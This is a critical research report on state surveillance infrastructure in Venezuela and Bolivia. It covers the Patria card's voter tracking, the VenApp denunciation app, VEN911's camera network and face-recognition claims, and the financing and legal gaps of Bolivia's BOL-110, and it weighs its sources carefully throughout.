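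Data collection continues long after registration. To stay eligible, users must keep their details up to date and answer surveys about their finances and purchases. The system also exchanges records with the national transport and social security institutes, so officials can check one set of answers against another.

Benefits arrive in a digital wallet. A text message from the number 3532 or a notification from the veMonedero app confirms each payment, according to Aray's *Bonos del Sistema Patria que pagarán desde este lunes* (2026). The user can then transfer the money to a bank, send it to relatives or spend it in shops. Related apps handle subsidised petrol and food boxes, and one, veQR, has also registered people for ruling-party rallies.

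Many of these steps add someone other than the user to the database:

| What the user reports or does | Who else enters the records |
|---|---|
| Registers a household | Its members and other close relatives |
| Reports a migrant's return to Venezuela | Relatives, friends and acquaintances |
| Reports medical care | The health workers who gave it |
| Sends or receives money | The person at the other end |
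| Lends a vehicle | The borrower |
| Names local contacts | People in communal councils and food committees |

In May 2026, a source named Amaya told the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, that people who never registered appear in Patria because a relative or contact listed them. Azpúrua and Puyosa found no step at which the system checks that these people agreed. A Venezuelan who refuses the card may therefore still be in the database, for example because a sister listed them to get a food box.

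The PSUV, rather than a state agency, is the registered holder of the system's web domain, patria.org.ve. Azpúrua and Puyosa take this as proof that party and state operate as one. The registration does show that citizens apply for public money at an address the party holds, but it is weaker evidence about who can read the records, because the database is separate from the domain. Cantv managed the database when Reuters investigated, and the EUAA names the Patria Foundation, under the vice-president's office, as the system's manager. There is better evidence of the party's access from election days.

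### Red points at the polls

For the regional elections of October 2017, the government set up kiosks called red points next to polling stations, where people could renew their cards. Penfold (2018) reports in *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* that by late afternoon the staff could see who had not yet renewed a card, and contacted those people to urge them to come. Some voters said they had to leave the card at the kiosk and collect it after voting. Penfold cautions that nobody could confirm such accounts across the country.

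In the presidential election of May 2018, Maduro promised a prize to people who scanned their cards at party kiosks called red points. Some later received a text message thanking them for supporting him. Cardholders and people familiar with the system told Reuters that the prizes never came. Azpúrua and Puyosa describe party staff at the kiosks scanning QR codes or typing identity numbers into a party database, then calling welfare recipients who had not appeared.

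Current and former Cantv employees said that the card's database recorded whether a person had voted, but not for whom. Officials encouraged people to believe that it recorded both. A food committee organiser in the city of Barinas said government managers had told her to warn recipients that their votes could be traced. This was false, but families that depended on the food boxes had no safe way to check.

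State employees came under more direct pressure. Workers at several government offices said their bosses had told them to send photographs of themselves at the polls. Reuters saw a justice ministry document listing employees who had not voted, and a Cantv manager said that government offices, including the state bank Banco Bicentenario, had sent Cantv lists of staff to find out who had voted. The document and the manager's account both point to officials using state records to check on people's political behaviour, and there is nothing comparable in Ecuador's case. The investigation describes no dismissals resulting from the lists, so it is less clear what happened to the employees on them.

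In the Miami Herald, Penfold estimated that the card might have raised turnout by 10 to 15%. His paper reports rises of that size in some cities, compared with the previous regional elections. But it also cites polls that cast doubt on the card's effect, in which 63% of people registered for food boxes said they had voted in October 2017, only slightly above the official turnout of 61%. Poorer people might still have voted less without the pressure. Penfold thinks intimidation also moved opposition voters to the government, but he acknowledges that ballot stuffing could explain part of the shift.

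### Who lost benefits, and who feared losing them

The clearest complaints come from people without a card. By 2018 the government was telling Venezuelans that they needed the card for medicine, pensions, food boxes and subsidised fuel. That August, retirees protested that the rule kept them from their pensions. A commission headed by opposition lawmaker Mariela Magallanes reported that some citizens got no food boxes because they had no card. Benito Urrea, a 76-year-old diabetic, told Reuters that a state doctor had refused him an insulin prescription and called him "right wing" because he had not enrolled. Reporters could not reach the doctor.

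Sources differ on whether households needed the card to receive food boxes. Rodríguez (2024) writes in *How Clientelism Works* that the food programme encouraged households to register through Patria but did not require it, while the EUAA's 2026 account lists the card as a requirement for the boxes. The rule may have varied by place and programme.

Local committees often needed no database to exclude people for their political views. These committees distribute the food, and pro-government organisations appoint most of their members. The person who delivers boxes on each block usually serves no more than 15 families and knows who attends which rally. Rodríguez cites committee members who openly defended putting government supporters first when food ran short. In the Caracas parish of La Pastora, one recipient said that a group of residents had stopped getting boxes after opposition legislators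 visited. These testimonies are credible, partly because some come from the people doing the excluding. But they are individual cases, and nobody has compiled a national count.

Coverage figures make mass exclusion from the food programme unlikely. ENCOVI, a university survey of 11,352 households in 2025, found that 81.7% of households received food boxes, according to the EUAA. Even the official result of the 2024 presidential election, which the opposition disputes, gave Maduro only 51.2% of the vote, so a programme this broad must reach many opponents. The survey's coverage figure would not show whether boxes arrived late or with items missing. One community member said that milk was removed from opposition supporters' boxes.

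Rodríguez explains that officials aren't necessarily favouring government supporters when those supporters receive more aid. Suppose a village has 50 government supporters and 50 opponents, and officials offer a box of aid to anyone who promises to vote for the government. All 50 supporters accept, because they lose nothing by promising, and 20 opponents accept too. Supporters make up 71% of recipients, although the officials turned nobody away.

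He got round the problem with an accident of politics. The opposition candidate led the vote for governor of Barinas state in November 2021, and the Supreme Court unexpectedly ordered a new election for 9 January 2022. The neighbouring state of Apure had no second vote. Rodríguez compared food deliveries before and after the announcement in both states:

effect of the election = (change in Barinas) − (change in Apure)

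The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both states, such as a national shortage. It assumes that deliveries in the two states would have changed in the same way without the repeat election. He found that the repeat election made voters in Barinas more likely to receive food, and that the increase was larger for moderate opposition and third-party voters than for others. The government was evidently courting people it might win over, but it lost the election by 14 points.

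The study is the best available evidence that politics affected who received benefits, but its findings do not fit a simple pattern of rewarding loyalists and depriving opponents. It covers food boxes in only one state and does not measure the card's effect. Neither Rodríguez nor Penfold measured how many people feared losing benefits, so the extent of that fear is unknown. But threats did occur. Azpúrua and Puyosa report that members of Marggie Orozco's community council threatened to exclude the 65-year-old doctor from social benefits. The members later denounced her over a WhatsApp message critical of the government, and a court sentenced her to 30 years in prison.

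### The case for the card as aid

The government presents the card as a welfare measure that protects Venezuelans from attack. The Ministerio del Poder Popular de Planificación's national plan, *Plan de la Patria de las 7T* (2024), includes it with the food boxes in a "system for protecting the people" against economic war, assassination attempts and invasions. Freddy Bernal, who ran the food programme from 2016 to 2020, called the charge of political bias "a complete lie" and said opposition supporters were part of the people too.

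Part of this defence is correct. Chávez's government did bring documents to people who had none. In the 2025 survey, 87% of households in extreme poverty received boxes from the food programme, compared with 63% of households that were not poor. Paying benefits electronically is also a reasonable choice for a state with millions of recipients.

But delivering a food box doesn't require recording whether the recipient belongs to a party or voted. Maduro himself undermined the claim of neutrality at a 2018 campaign rally, where he proposed a prize for cardholders who voted and described the bargain as "You give, I give."

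### An app for reporting neighbours

VenApp, a separate app, let people give the government information about those around them. It runs on a Panama-based company's commercial platform. According to Azpúrua and Puyosa, an early version tracked the mobilisation of PSUV supporters in the 2021 regional elections. The app opened to the public in 2022 as a messaging service. In 2023 the government relaunched it for reporting power cuts, broken water pipes and other failures, and each report included the user's location.

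After the disputed presidential election of July 2024, a new function in the app let users report protests and people who had worked for the opposition campaign. Amnesty International (2024) described the app as apparently repurposed, which is a fair description of the change to its complaints service, although the app was first used for party work. Reporting categories included "disruption of public order" and the spread of false information, both vague enough to cover ordinary dissent. Reports went to the armed forces and civilian militia units.

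Apple and Google removed VenApp from their app stores in August 2024 after a public outcry. It kept working on phones that already had it, and its operators now run it mainly as a website. In October 2025, Maduro asked for a function that would let people report everything they saw and heard, according to the EUAA.

Azpúrua and Puyosa count VenApp among the tools of Operation Knock Knock, the wave of door-to-door arrests that followed the 2024 vote. Global Voices' *VenApp, the Chavista app co-opted for harassment in Venezuela* (2024) also places it within a campaign of digital repression. There is therefore strong evidence that the state solicited denunciations through the app, but it is less clear how many arrests resulted. The prosecutions that *Watch the Watchers* recounts in detail began with police monitoring of social media, messages in WhatsApp groups or complaints from people who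 knew the accused, rather than with an identified VenApp report.

### Patria since January 2026

The system outlasted Maduro, whom US forces removed on 3 January 2026. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. In March, Azpúrua and Puyosa reported that the surveillance infrastructure, including the state apps, was still fully operational.

Payments have also continued. In August, Ciudad CCS's *Sistema Patria activa bonos del 3 al 8 de agosto* (2026) listed a family bonus of 11,190 bolívares for heads of household and a separate bonus, starting at 80,119 bolívares, for state employees in positions of trust and on special payrolls. *Comienza la entrega del Bono Único Familiar por el Sistema Patria* (Reina, 2026) reported that another round of the family bonus began on 4 December.

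Regular payments are good evidence that Patria works, but they don't show whether officials still consult its records of party membership and voting. Shutting down the whole system would deprive families of money they need. The government could instead delete the political records, move Patria's domain to a state agency and let people see what relatives and neighbours have entered about them, all without interrupting payments.

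## What is Venezuela's VEN911 network, and what has it been used for?

VEN911 is Venezuela's national emergency and video surveillance system. Its staff answer emergency calls, send out ambulances and patrols, and watch streets through about 4,200 working cameras. The cameras record anyone who walks past, unlike the Patria system, which depends on what people report about themselves and each other. But VEN911 is a fraction of the size the government promised in 2013, and there is less evidence that officials used it against opponents than that they used the homeland card this way.

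### The plan for 30,000 cameras

In August 2013 the interior minister, Miguel Rodríguez Torres, announced a goal of 30,000 cameras nationwide, plus other sensors that would collect information in real time. CEIEC, the integrator for ECU-911, would supply the equipment. The government presented the project as a response to crime, which was a real problem. There were about 16,000 murders in 2012, according to official statistics.

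The minister later said the first cameras would start work that November in Sucre, an opposition-run municipality in eastern Caracas, and that he hoped to reach 16 cities within two years, AFP reported. He put the cost at about $1.06 billion. Azpúrua and Puyosa give $1.2 billion in their March 2026 report, the fullest account of VEN911, but the story they cite for the announcement, in the newspaper La Voz, carried the AFP report with the lower figure. Only the contract could confirm the price, and neither figure shows how much Venezuela eventually paid.

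Some Venezuelans doubted the plan from the start. Caracas Chronicles' *Boondoggle Chronicles* (2013) joked about the commission somebody must have negotiated, and suggested that the minister had meant "sensation" when he promised "a situation of security". Earlier projects also gave grounds for doubt. Between 2009 and 2013, Venezuela had set aside about $80 million, under an agreement with Cuba, for the emergency centres that preceded VEN911, but Azpúrua and Puyosa found no clear evidence that those projects were fully carried out.

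Officials have since given three counts of the cameras:

| Date | Cameras | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 30,000 planned | Interior minister Rodríguez Torres |
| June 2025 | 3,920 operational | VEN911's commander, Neptalí Rodríguez |
| December 2025 | About 7,000 | Interior minister Diosdado Cabello |
| November 2026 | Just over 4,200 active | VEN911's annual report |

The June 2025 figure is 13% of the number planned, ten years after the minister's deadline. Cabello's figure six months later would mean the network grew by nearly 80% in half a year, which is hard to believe given the latest count. *Ven 911 alcanza más de cuatro mil 200 cámaras instaladas* (Aray, 2026) reports that VEN911 had more than 4,200 cameras at its anniversary in late November 2026, after adding 187 and repairing 121 in the previous 365 days. Without those 308, it would have had about 3,900, almost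 exactly the June 2025 number. If Cabello was right, some 3,000 cameras must have failed within a year, and the published summary mentions no such loss.

The interior minister may have included private cameras in his figure of 7,000. In April 2025 he said that VEN911 was linked to cameras in shopping centres and residential complexes, and in November he told mayors to press businesses to turn their cameras towards the street. He also had a reason to exaggerate, because a large number helps a minister who wants people to feel watched. The EUAA has since repeated the figure in a reference document on Venezuela, attributing it to the interior ministry.

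The planned figure of 30,000 cameras is even easier to misuse. Seed Daily's *Venezuela to install 30000 cameras to combat crime* opened by saying that Venezuela "is installing" 30,000 cameras, although the minister had only stated a goal. Quoting that number as the size of the network overstates it by a factor of about seven.

VEN911 is also a working emergency service. In its latest reporting year, it handled more than three million calls and 140,000 incidents, and its crews carried out over 36,600 ambulance transfers and treatments. It has more employees than cameras, with a staff of over 4,900.

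### Centres and equipment

In June 2025 VEN911 had 26 command centres: one national, 19 state and six municipal. By November 2026 it had 28. A general directs the system, which belongs to the interior ministry. Since 2019 the police have patrolled small areas called Peace Quadrants, while VEN911 does the central monitoring.

CEIEC restructured the whole system, including video, emergency dispatch and data analysis. Its most recognisable equipment is a mobile command unit that raises several cameras on a telescopic mast. Many of the street cameras come from two other Chinese manufacturers, Hikvision and Dahua. Hikvision also sells the recorders and management software that several municipalities use. In the poorer districts of Sucre, where the pilot began, researchers saw older cameras alongside newer Dahua models. Cantv installed many of Sucre's cameras and connected them by fibre-optic cable.

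Coverage is uneven. In June 2025 the Libertador municipality in central Caracas had 774 cameras, about a fifth of the national total. Maracaibo, the country's second city, shares 178 with a neighbouring municipality and the bridge over the lake, according to *Activan 48 cámaras de televigilancia en zonas estratégicas en municipios del Zulia* (Andrade, 2026). That total includes 48 cameras that the Zulia state government had just switched on under an agreement with VEN911.

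Such agreements let a governor or mayor extend the national network, much as Ecuadorian municipalities have done with ECU-911. In the state of Trujillo, the command centre that opened in April 2025 monitors 72 Dahua cameras in the city of Valera. It also works with a government programme that receives complaints through VenApp, the app the government used in 2024 to collect reports on protesters. Azpúrua and Puyosa describe this as a link between agencies. Officials in one building can see both video and complaints from the public, but that doesn't prove that any software matches the two.

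### Face and plate recognition in Los Teques

The best evidence of advanced analytics comes from Los Teques, the capital of Miranda state, south-west of Caracas. Its mayor, Farith Fraija, began installing cameras in 2022, starting with 20 connected to a VEN911 room named SOS Guaicaipuro after the municipality. By December 2025 he reported 400 cameras at the entrances to the city, on main avenues and in squares, housing estates and poor neighbourhoods. Hikvision made all the cameras.

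In October 2025 Fraija published a video of the control room. The screens showed the interface of a Hikvision network video recorder, which stores the camera feeds and can analyse them. Azpúrua and Puyosa identified the version and listed its functions as face recognition, plate reading, people counting and heat maps of where crowds gather. Operators can also steer some cameras with a joystick to follow a person or a car.

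Cabello visited in November and called the system extraordinary because "everything can be detected". He added that it helped identify people who tried to act with impunity. Azpúrua and Puyosa take his words as an admission that the system's purpose is political control. That is a lot to infer from them, since police chiefs in many democracies praise their cameras in much the same terms.

The mayor's video is good evidence that Los Teques owns the software, and a frame from it shows plate reading on screen. It is weaker evidence that operators use face recognition, because a camera network can have a face-recognition menu that nobody has set up. Neither Fraija nor Cabello has said which list of faces the operators use, how many alerts they get or how often the alerts are right.

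### Chacao, where the opposition bought the same equipment

The ruling party does not control Chacao, a small, wealthy municipality in Caracas. Its mayor, Gustavo Duque, belongs to Fuerza Vecinal, which is not formally part of the government's coalition. He calls Chacao's camera system the most modern in the country and says it recognises faces and number plates. The municipality runs at least 310 cameras with Hikvision equipment and management software, more than Zulia's state government has for Maracaibo. Chacao has about one camera for every 200 residents, while VEN911 has roughly one for every 6,400 Venezuelans.

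Local demand for security explains much of this, and it can lead an opposition mayor to want the same cameras as the interior minister and buy them from the same company. Chacao's mayor advertises the cameras to voters, as mayors do elsewhere in the region, and the municipality has installed emergency buttons that connect people to an operator by video.

It is less clear whether the national government can watch Chacao's video. Azpúrua and Puyosa found signs that the municipal control centre and VEN911 coordinate their operations, but no evidence of technical integration, such as a live feed between them. Puyosa and Azpúrua (2026) make a stronger claim in *Venezuela's Digital Repression and Surveillance System*, their fact sheet for a US congressional hearing, that national security forces can access the cameras without a judge's authorisation. Both statements can be true, because officers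 could demand recordings from the municipality without a direct connection to its system.

An anonymous security official in Caracas said that control centre staff follow a protocol for "anomalous events", a category that includes demonstrations. The protocol lets them activate extra monitoring and coordinate deployments. According to the official, staff have also switched off municipal cameras in places where agencies such as military counterintelligence were about to carry out a raid, so that the system would not record it. This matters because video of a raid could help a detainee's lawyer.

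### Evidence of use against opponents

In July 2022 security forces detained activists within hours of their painting opposition slogans near Avenida Libertador in Chacao. The activists, most of them young people associated with the opposition party Voluntad Popular, were charged with incitement to hatred and conspiracy. Azpúrua and Puyosa write that civil society organisations documented evidence suggesting that camera footage had helped to identify the activists. The two writers don't name the organisations or describe the footage. Cameras could explain such quick arrests on a busy avenue in a district full of them, but so could a passing patrol or an informer.

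After the presidential election of July 2024, security forces arbitrarily detained around 2,400 people in a crackdown on protests, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Azpúrua and Puyosa report that on 16 July 2025 Cabello acknowledged on his television programme that street cameras had played a key role in identifying protesters. This would be the most important admission on record, since Cabello is the minister in charge of VEN911.

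In the words they quote from the broadcast, Cabello does not claim that cameras had identified anyone in 2024, though he may have said so elsewhere in the programme. He complained that opposition youths used to provoke the police and film only the reaction, then warned: "Now there are cameras everywhere, so behave yourselves, they're watching you." This was a threat to future protesters from a minister who could carry it out, and it shows that he wanted people to connect cameras with punishment. The wider accusation is still plausible, because police anywhere would search the video after a riot, but the prosecutions that Azpúrua and Puyosa detail began with online messages or informers.

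Three weeks later, on 7 August 2025, Cabello did show camera footage of a man leaving a bag near a new monument in Plaza Venezuela, next to a building of the intelligence service SEBIN. The government said the bag held explosives and arrested thirteen people. It then released a confession by the man and accused the opposition leader María Corina Machado of being one of the masterminds. If there was a bomb, using the video was ordinary police work. The footage could show a man with a bag, but the accusation against Machado rested on other evidence, chiefly a confession made in custody.

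The clearest case came in January 2026, after Maduro's fall. Relatives of political prisoners had been camping for weeks outside Zone 7, a police detention centre in Sucre, to demand releases the government had promised. On 21 January officers put a camera on a tripod on the roof of a riot-control vehicle and connected it to the control panel of another camera on a nearby pole. They pointed it at the tents where the families slept and at the area the families used as a toilet. The relatives filmed the officers, who said the camera was legal because the camp was in a security zone around the police building.

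The target is visible in this case and the families were there for a political reason, so it meets the fifth level of evidence better than anything in Ecuador. It does not establish that VEN911 operators watched the video. The pole camera may belong to the national network or only to the police compound. This made little difference to the families, and the officers evidently did not mind being seen.

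Security forces also film protests from drones. The drones supplied under the VEN911 contracts were little used and now seem to be out of service, and the agencies have since bought newer models separately. Conexión Segura y Libre's monitoring programme has documented at least twenty cases of drones over opposition rallies and similar events. On 3 August 2024, one of these drones zoomed in on Machado's face as she took off a hood to climb onto a truck at a rally in Caracas. Delcy Rodríguez, then vice-president, published the footage.

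Some of the network's effect may not depend on what its cameras can do, because people deciding whether to join a march cannot tell if a nearby camera works. Activists in Caracas told Azpúrua and Puyosa that from 2024 they held smaller meetings, changed locations often and avoided public places. People in informal polls called the network "the party's cameras". These polls don't measure how common such fears are, and the activists had other reasons to be afraid, including door-to-door arrests and phone searches.

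### What researchers infer from sales material

Some of the most alarming descriptions of VEN911 are based on marketing material. Azpúrua and Puyosa describe infrastructure from ZTE, which built the homeland card's database, and infer what the network could do from ZTE's web pages on its Smart City and government cloud products. They write that it may be able to follow people of interest continuously, and that officials could compare camera data with the Patria registry and intercepted communications. They also say that the extent of ZTE's involvement in VEN911 is unclear. A system combining these sources is technically feasible, but they present no contract or screenshot showing that Venezuela built one.

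The March report's summary describes advanced face recognition operating without safeguards, but its detailed chapter calls comprehensive use of the technology uncertain and rates real-time identification of any passer-by as less likely. The chapter's more cautious account fits the evidence better. Los Teques and Chacao advertise face recognition, and some Dahua cameras support it, but these do not amount to a national face recognition system.

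Venezuela's dealings with Belarus also suggest that VEN911 lacked good face recognition across its network, since the interior ministry would otherwise have had less reason to shop for it. Between 2021 and 2023 the ministry discussed buying Kipod, a program from the Belarusian company Synesis that recognises faces, reads plates and detects crowds. One demonstration for Venezuelan officials used an image of protests in Caracas to illustrate smoke detection. In 2023 the admiral who then ran VEN911 watched the software in use at a Minsk police centre.

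Azpúrua and Puyosa could not establish whether Venezuela ever bought Kipod, but the EUAA cited their report when it wrote that Belarus had "reportedly supplied" the software. The claim about ZTE also became firmer. By July 2026, Puyosa and Azpúrua were telling Congress as fact that the company had built the data layer underneath VEN911, but they described no new evidence for it. Officials who decide asylum claims or sanctions may read only the later, firmer versions.

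### The network after Maduro

Like Patria, VEN911 kept running under Delcy Rodríguez after Maduro's removal in January 2026, and the people in charge of it stayed. Cabello was still security minister in November, according to Roldán (2026) in *Gobierno de Venezuela resalta avances en materia de seguridad ciudadana*, and the general who had reported 3,920 cameras in June 2025 was still the network's director. The EUAA reports that in March a UN fact-finding mission noted that several senior officials it had identified as responsible for crimes against humanity kept high posts in the government and security forces.

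Rodríguez's one large change, on paper, was to dissolve CESPPA on 9 February. Maduro's government had created the body in October 2013, within weeks of the camera deal. It gathered information from all the security services and could classify whatever it considered sensitive. Azpúrua and Puyosa called its abolition the most significant reform of Venezuelan intelligence in over a decade and attributed it partly to US pressure to remove Cuban and Iranian influence. By July they were less positive, because CESPPA's functions had moved to the president's office and very little else in the surveillance system had changed. Ecuador's replacement of SENAIN in 2018 had also changed very little.

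VEN911's cameras stayed on after CESPPA was abolished, and SEBIN and military counterintelligence, the agencies that carry out arrests, remained in place. The US government wants Chinese companies out of Venezuela, and their departure could disrupt VEN911 more than any decree on intelligence, but the network continued to grow during 2026. In July the governor of Mérida opened a VEN911 control room in the town of El Vigía, with 29 cameras covering a main road and its three tunnels, according to Urbina's *Gobernador de Mérida inaugura Sala de Vigilancia y Control del Sistema VEN-911* (2026). The same month, Cantv was laying fibre for the system in Puerto Ayacucho, near the Colombian border, as CiudadCCS's *Fibra óptica fortalece el sistema VEN 911 en Puerto Ayacucho* (2026) reports.

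Two earthquakes on 24 June tested VEN911's emergency response. Its annual report praises its staff for working on the front line. Puyosa and Azpúrua describe the state's rescue effort in the first 48 hours as minimal, and note that the government used that time to collect more data on the population through VenApp and Patria. Both systems have a record of political use, though asking people by app where they are and what they need is reasonable after an earthquake.

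CiudadCCS's *Cámaras de seguridad garantizarán cumplimiento de normas en la ciudad* reported on 1 December 2026 that "smart" cameras in Caracas would check whether residents put out their rubbish at the permitted times, from six to seven in the morning and five to six in the evening. Officials will fine those who don't. The city foundation in charge has linked its earlier cameras to VEN911, so officials might also use that network, which the government justified in 2013 by the murder rate, to enforce the rubbish schedule.

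## What happened to Bolivia's BOL-110 as governments changed?

Evo Morales opened BOL-110, Bolivia's command and camera system for public security, on 20 August 2019. Less than three months later he resigned and left the country. Bolivia has since had three presidents: Jeanine Áñez, a conservative senator who took over that November; Luis Arce, Morales's former economy minister, who won the 2020 election; and Rodrigo Paz, in office since November 2025. None of them appears to have shut the system down. But much less public information is available about BOL-110 than about ECU-911 or VEN911, and the best-known claim about its cameras appeared in a magazine published by the US military.

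### Two loans, one price

The financing is the best-documented part. *Decreto Supremo N° 3024* (2016) authorised Bolivia's ambassador in Beijing to borrow up to 350 million yuan from China Eximbank, a Chinese state bank. The two sides signed on 19 December 2016, and Bolivia's legislature approved the loan a month later in *Ley N° 895* (2017). Arce countersigned that law, which made the treasury responsible for repayment. *Decreto Supremo N° 3593* (2018) authorised a second loan of the same size, which the legislature approved in *Ley N° 1089* (2018). The Ministry of Government, Bolivia's interior ministry, was to carry out the project each loan funded.

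The first loan paid for a national command centre in the Miraflores district of La Paz and for cameras there and in neighbouring El Alto. The second was for control centres in other cities. CEIEC was the contractor, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 350 million government concessional loan for Phase I*, and Bolivia pays 2% interest over 15 years, compared with the roughly 7% that Ecuador probably paid for ECU-911.

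At the opening, Morales put the cost of the first phase at $50 million and the second at $55 million, roughly what each loan was worth when Bolivia signed it. The widely reported $105 million therefore covers both phases. *Privacidad en Bolivia* (León Coronado, 2020), a report for the Bolivian digital-rights group InternetBolivia.org, lists the equipment Morales announced that day and gives its cost as over $105 million, about twice the correct figure. The report also names Huawei as a builder alongside CEIEC. The supply contract would show what Huawei provided, if anything.

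### 550 cameras or 600?

Morales said the system had 550 cameras, according to El País' *Inauguran nuevo sistema para combatir inseguridad*, a report in the Bolivian newspaper of that name. AidData describes 32 consoles for monitoring 620 cameras, and English-language coverage usually gives 600. Other equipment also differs between the project description and the president's speech:

| Equipment | AidData's project description | Morales at the opening |
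|---|---|---|
| Street cameras | 620 | 550 |
| Drones | 5 | 5 |
| Emergency kits for taxis and public transport | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Police radios | 600 | 60 |

Much of AidData's list is equipment that Bolivia "was to" receive. The most likely explanation is that the plan called for 620 cameras, 550 were in place on the day, and somebody rounded one of these numbers to 600. AidData also warns that it cannot tell which equipment belonged to which phase, so some of the missing radios may have come later. It also lists a Chinese donation of 570 cameras to the Bolivian police, which are possibly the same cameras under another heading. An inventory would resolve these discrepancies, but the three main counts are within 13% of each other.

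### Did they all recognise faces?

Diálogo Americas, a magazine published by US Southern Command, the US military's headquarters for most of Latin America, reported without giving a source that Bolivia had installed 600 "facial recognition cameras". El País reported that Morales talked about artificial intelligence at the opening, but it gave no number for cameras that recognise faces.

León Coronado calls face recognition one of BOL-110's main features, but writes only that its cameras "would have" the capability. He also says that CEIEC and Huawei are building a system that can identify any of 1.3 billion people in three seconds, though Bolivia has about 12 million. His footnote cites a Hong Kong newspaper article about a national face database in China, so the claim is not evidence of what BOL-110 can do.

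As in Rio, the number of cameras does not show how many can run face recognition. None of these accounts names BOL-110's software, gives the number of licences, describes a list of wanted people or reports any alerts. Parts of the system may well have had face recognition, since Chinese suppliers were selling it widely by 2019, but the claim that all the cameras had it is unsupported.

The evidence about number plates is better. Diálogo Americas quotes Wilfredo Chávez, the vice-minister for citizen security, telling a Bolivian radio station that the government intended to buy another 840 cameras for the second phase, and that these would be able to check plates. He was describing a plan, though, and his wording suggests that the first cameras may not have been able to read plates.

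Biometric Update's *Chinese biometric surveillance technology deployed internationally amid criticism* soon repeated Diálogo Americas' figures of 600 face-recognition cameras and 840 plate readers, and credited the magazine. It also took the $105 million figure from the magazine's article, which had taken it from the Bolivian newspaper Opinión. The two publications therefore count as only one source for the face-recognition claim.

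Southern Command has an interest in discouraging governments from buying Chinese technology. Its magazine's article quotes two experts, who work in Peru and the Dominican Republic and comment on such systems in general. One says that authorities "can use these tools for repression", which is true but is not evidence of what Bolivian police had done. The article needs checking for these reasons, but it is still worth using because its camera count is close to the president's own and it includes a useful quotation from Chávez.

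### Rules on access, retention and audit

BOL-110's legal basis is Law 264 of 2012, the *Ley del Sistema Nacional de Seguridad Ciudadana "Para una Vida Segura"*, which predates the system by seven years. Article 47 requires the interior ministry and local governments to supply the police with electronic surveillance systems and dispatch centres. Only the police may operate them, and they may use them against minor infractions as well as crimes.

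Article 50 requires banks, utilities, public bodies and busy entertainment venues to install cameras, and gives the police access to the recordings and the camera systems for investigations. It does not mention a judge. Article 51 provides for agreements with telephone companies so that the cameras can use their networks. Article 49, which is about fuel, requires a radio tag on every motor vehicle in the country and readers at every petrol station. The fuel regulator must share the data online with the interior ministry. These data may reveal more about people's movements than the early cameras did.

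The law therefore establishes who operates the cameras, but its chapter on surveillance technology contains little else. It does not limit how long the police may keep video, require a log of who watched or searched it, or give any outside body the power to inspect the system. Elsewhere, Law 264 provides that information about public security will be available to the population and that officials will account for their spending. Citizens could use those provisions to ask what a camera cost, but probably not to find out who had watched its video. Bolivia also had no general data protection law to supply the missing rules.

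The government drafted a law specifically for BOL-110, and it was before the legislature in October 2019, when the cameras were already running. León Coronado summarises its main provisions. The law would have required public institutions to connect their data to the system and barred them from refusing a request for information about a particular person from the interministerial security commission, a group of six ministers chaired by the interior minister. It would also have made all information the system generated confidential.

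The political crisis that month halted debate on the bill. This left BOL-110 without rules of its own, but the bill would have given ministers much wider access to personal data and made outside scrutiny harder.

### The 2019 crisis and the Áñez government

BOL-110 was two months old when protests broke out over the presidential election of 20 October 2019. No evidence has surfaced that police used its cameras to identify protesters in the following weeks, or that prosecutors later used its video in cases against supporters of either side. Both could have done so, because the cameras covered La Paz and El Alto and the police controlled them. By early November, however, police units were mutinying against Morales, so he could not rely on the police to run the system he had bought.

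The Áñez government did monitor its critics, but in the known cases it did so online, where police could read posts without BOL-110. Áñez's interior minister, Arturo Murillo, spoke publicly of "cyber-patrols", and in 2020 the government issued decrees that penalised disinformation.

The system's expansion continued under Áñez. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 350 million government concessional loan for BOL-110* gives 20 August 2019 as the second phase's completion date, which must be a mistake. Morales opened the first phase that day and still described the second as a future cost. The loan balances also show that Bolivia had drawn only about 60% of the second loan by the end of 2019.

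Bolivia had drawn about 90% of the loan by the end of 2021. AidData records no new money in 2021, so Bolivia must have drawn about 105 million yuan ($15 million) of that in 2020. Áñez was president until early November 2020, and most of that year's money probably arrived while she was in office. Her government kept using the Chinese loan taken out under Morales, although it had broken with much of his foreign policy.

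Santa Cruz, Bolivia's largest city and a centre of opposition to Morales, joined the second phase in August 2020. The acting mayor, Angélica Sosa, sent the city council an agreement with the interior ministry on 18 August, and the council ratified it the next day in *Resolución Municipal 173/2019-2020* (2020). Support for the project in city hall predated the Áñez government. The resolution relied on an internal city memo from 2018, which had concluded that BOL-110 would help the police respond and reduce insecurity.

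The resolution's two operative articles ratify the agreement and require the city administration to carry it out. Neither article covers who may watch the video, how long it may be kept or who checks its use. The agreement may contain such rules, but a single day left little time for questions.

### Arce, Paz and the police

Under Arce, Bolivia finished drawing the first loan and began to repay it. About the last tenth of the money arrived in 2021, two years after the opening. This may have been a final payment conditional on the contractor finishing the work, though AidData gives no reason. In 2022 and 2023 Bolivia paid back $9.4 million in principal and interest and still owed $41.8 million. The last instalment is due in December 2031, so repayments for the cameras bought under Morales will continue under Paz and his successor.

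It is less clear what the second loan bought. The plan included control centres in Santa Cruz, Warnes, El Alto, Trinidad, Cobija and Oruro, and in 2019 officials expected every police command in the country to have the system by the end of that year. The loan records show payments but not which centres opened or how many cameras work. On the five levels of evidence, the second phase was certainly contracted and at least partly installed, but there is little evidence of how well it works.

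The system, or at least its staff, still seems to be active under Paz. In September 2026 La Paz's city government set up a monitoring centre for the Entrada Universitaria, a large student dance parade. Erbol's *Entrada Universitaria* (2026) reported that the centre would work with the police and staff of "system 110". This is probably BOL-110, although 110 is also the police emergency number. The city's security director said La Paz had more than 1,000 cameras and over 600 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, but did not say how many of the cameras came from the Chinese project.

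The police command BOL-110 and answer to the president through the interior minister. Their commander in December 2026 was Adrián Álvarez, who announced drones and patrols for the end-of-year holidays, according to eju.tv's *Policía desplegará drones y patrullajes en toda Bolivia por las fiestas* (2026). The officer who runs the national centre day to day is harder to identify.

Law 264 lets only the police operate surveillance cameras, so a local government cannot use the cameras it buys if the police refuse to take them over. In Bermejo, on the Argentine border, 300 cameras that cost 20 million bolivianos, nearly $3 million at the old official exchange rate, have never been used. eju.tv's *Bermejo* (2026) reported that the police had refused to take over the system, as they had in the city of Tarija, and that a criminal case over this had ended without a trial.

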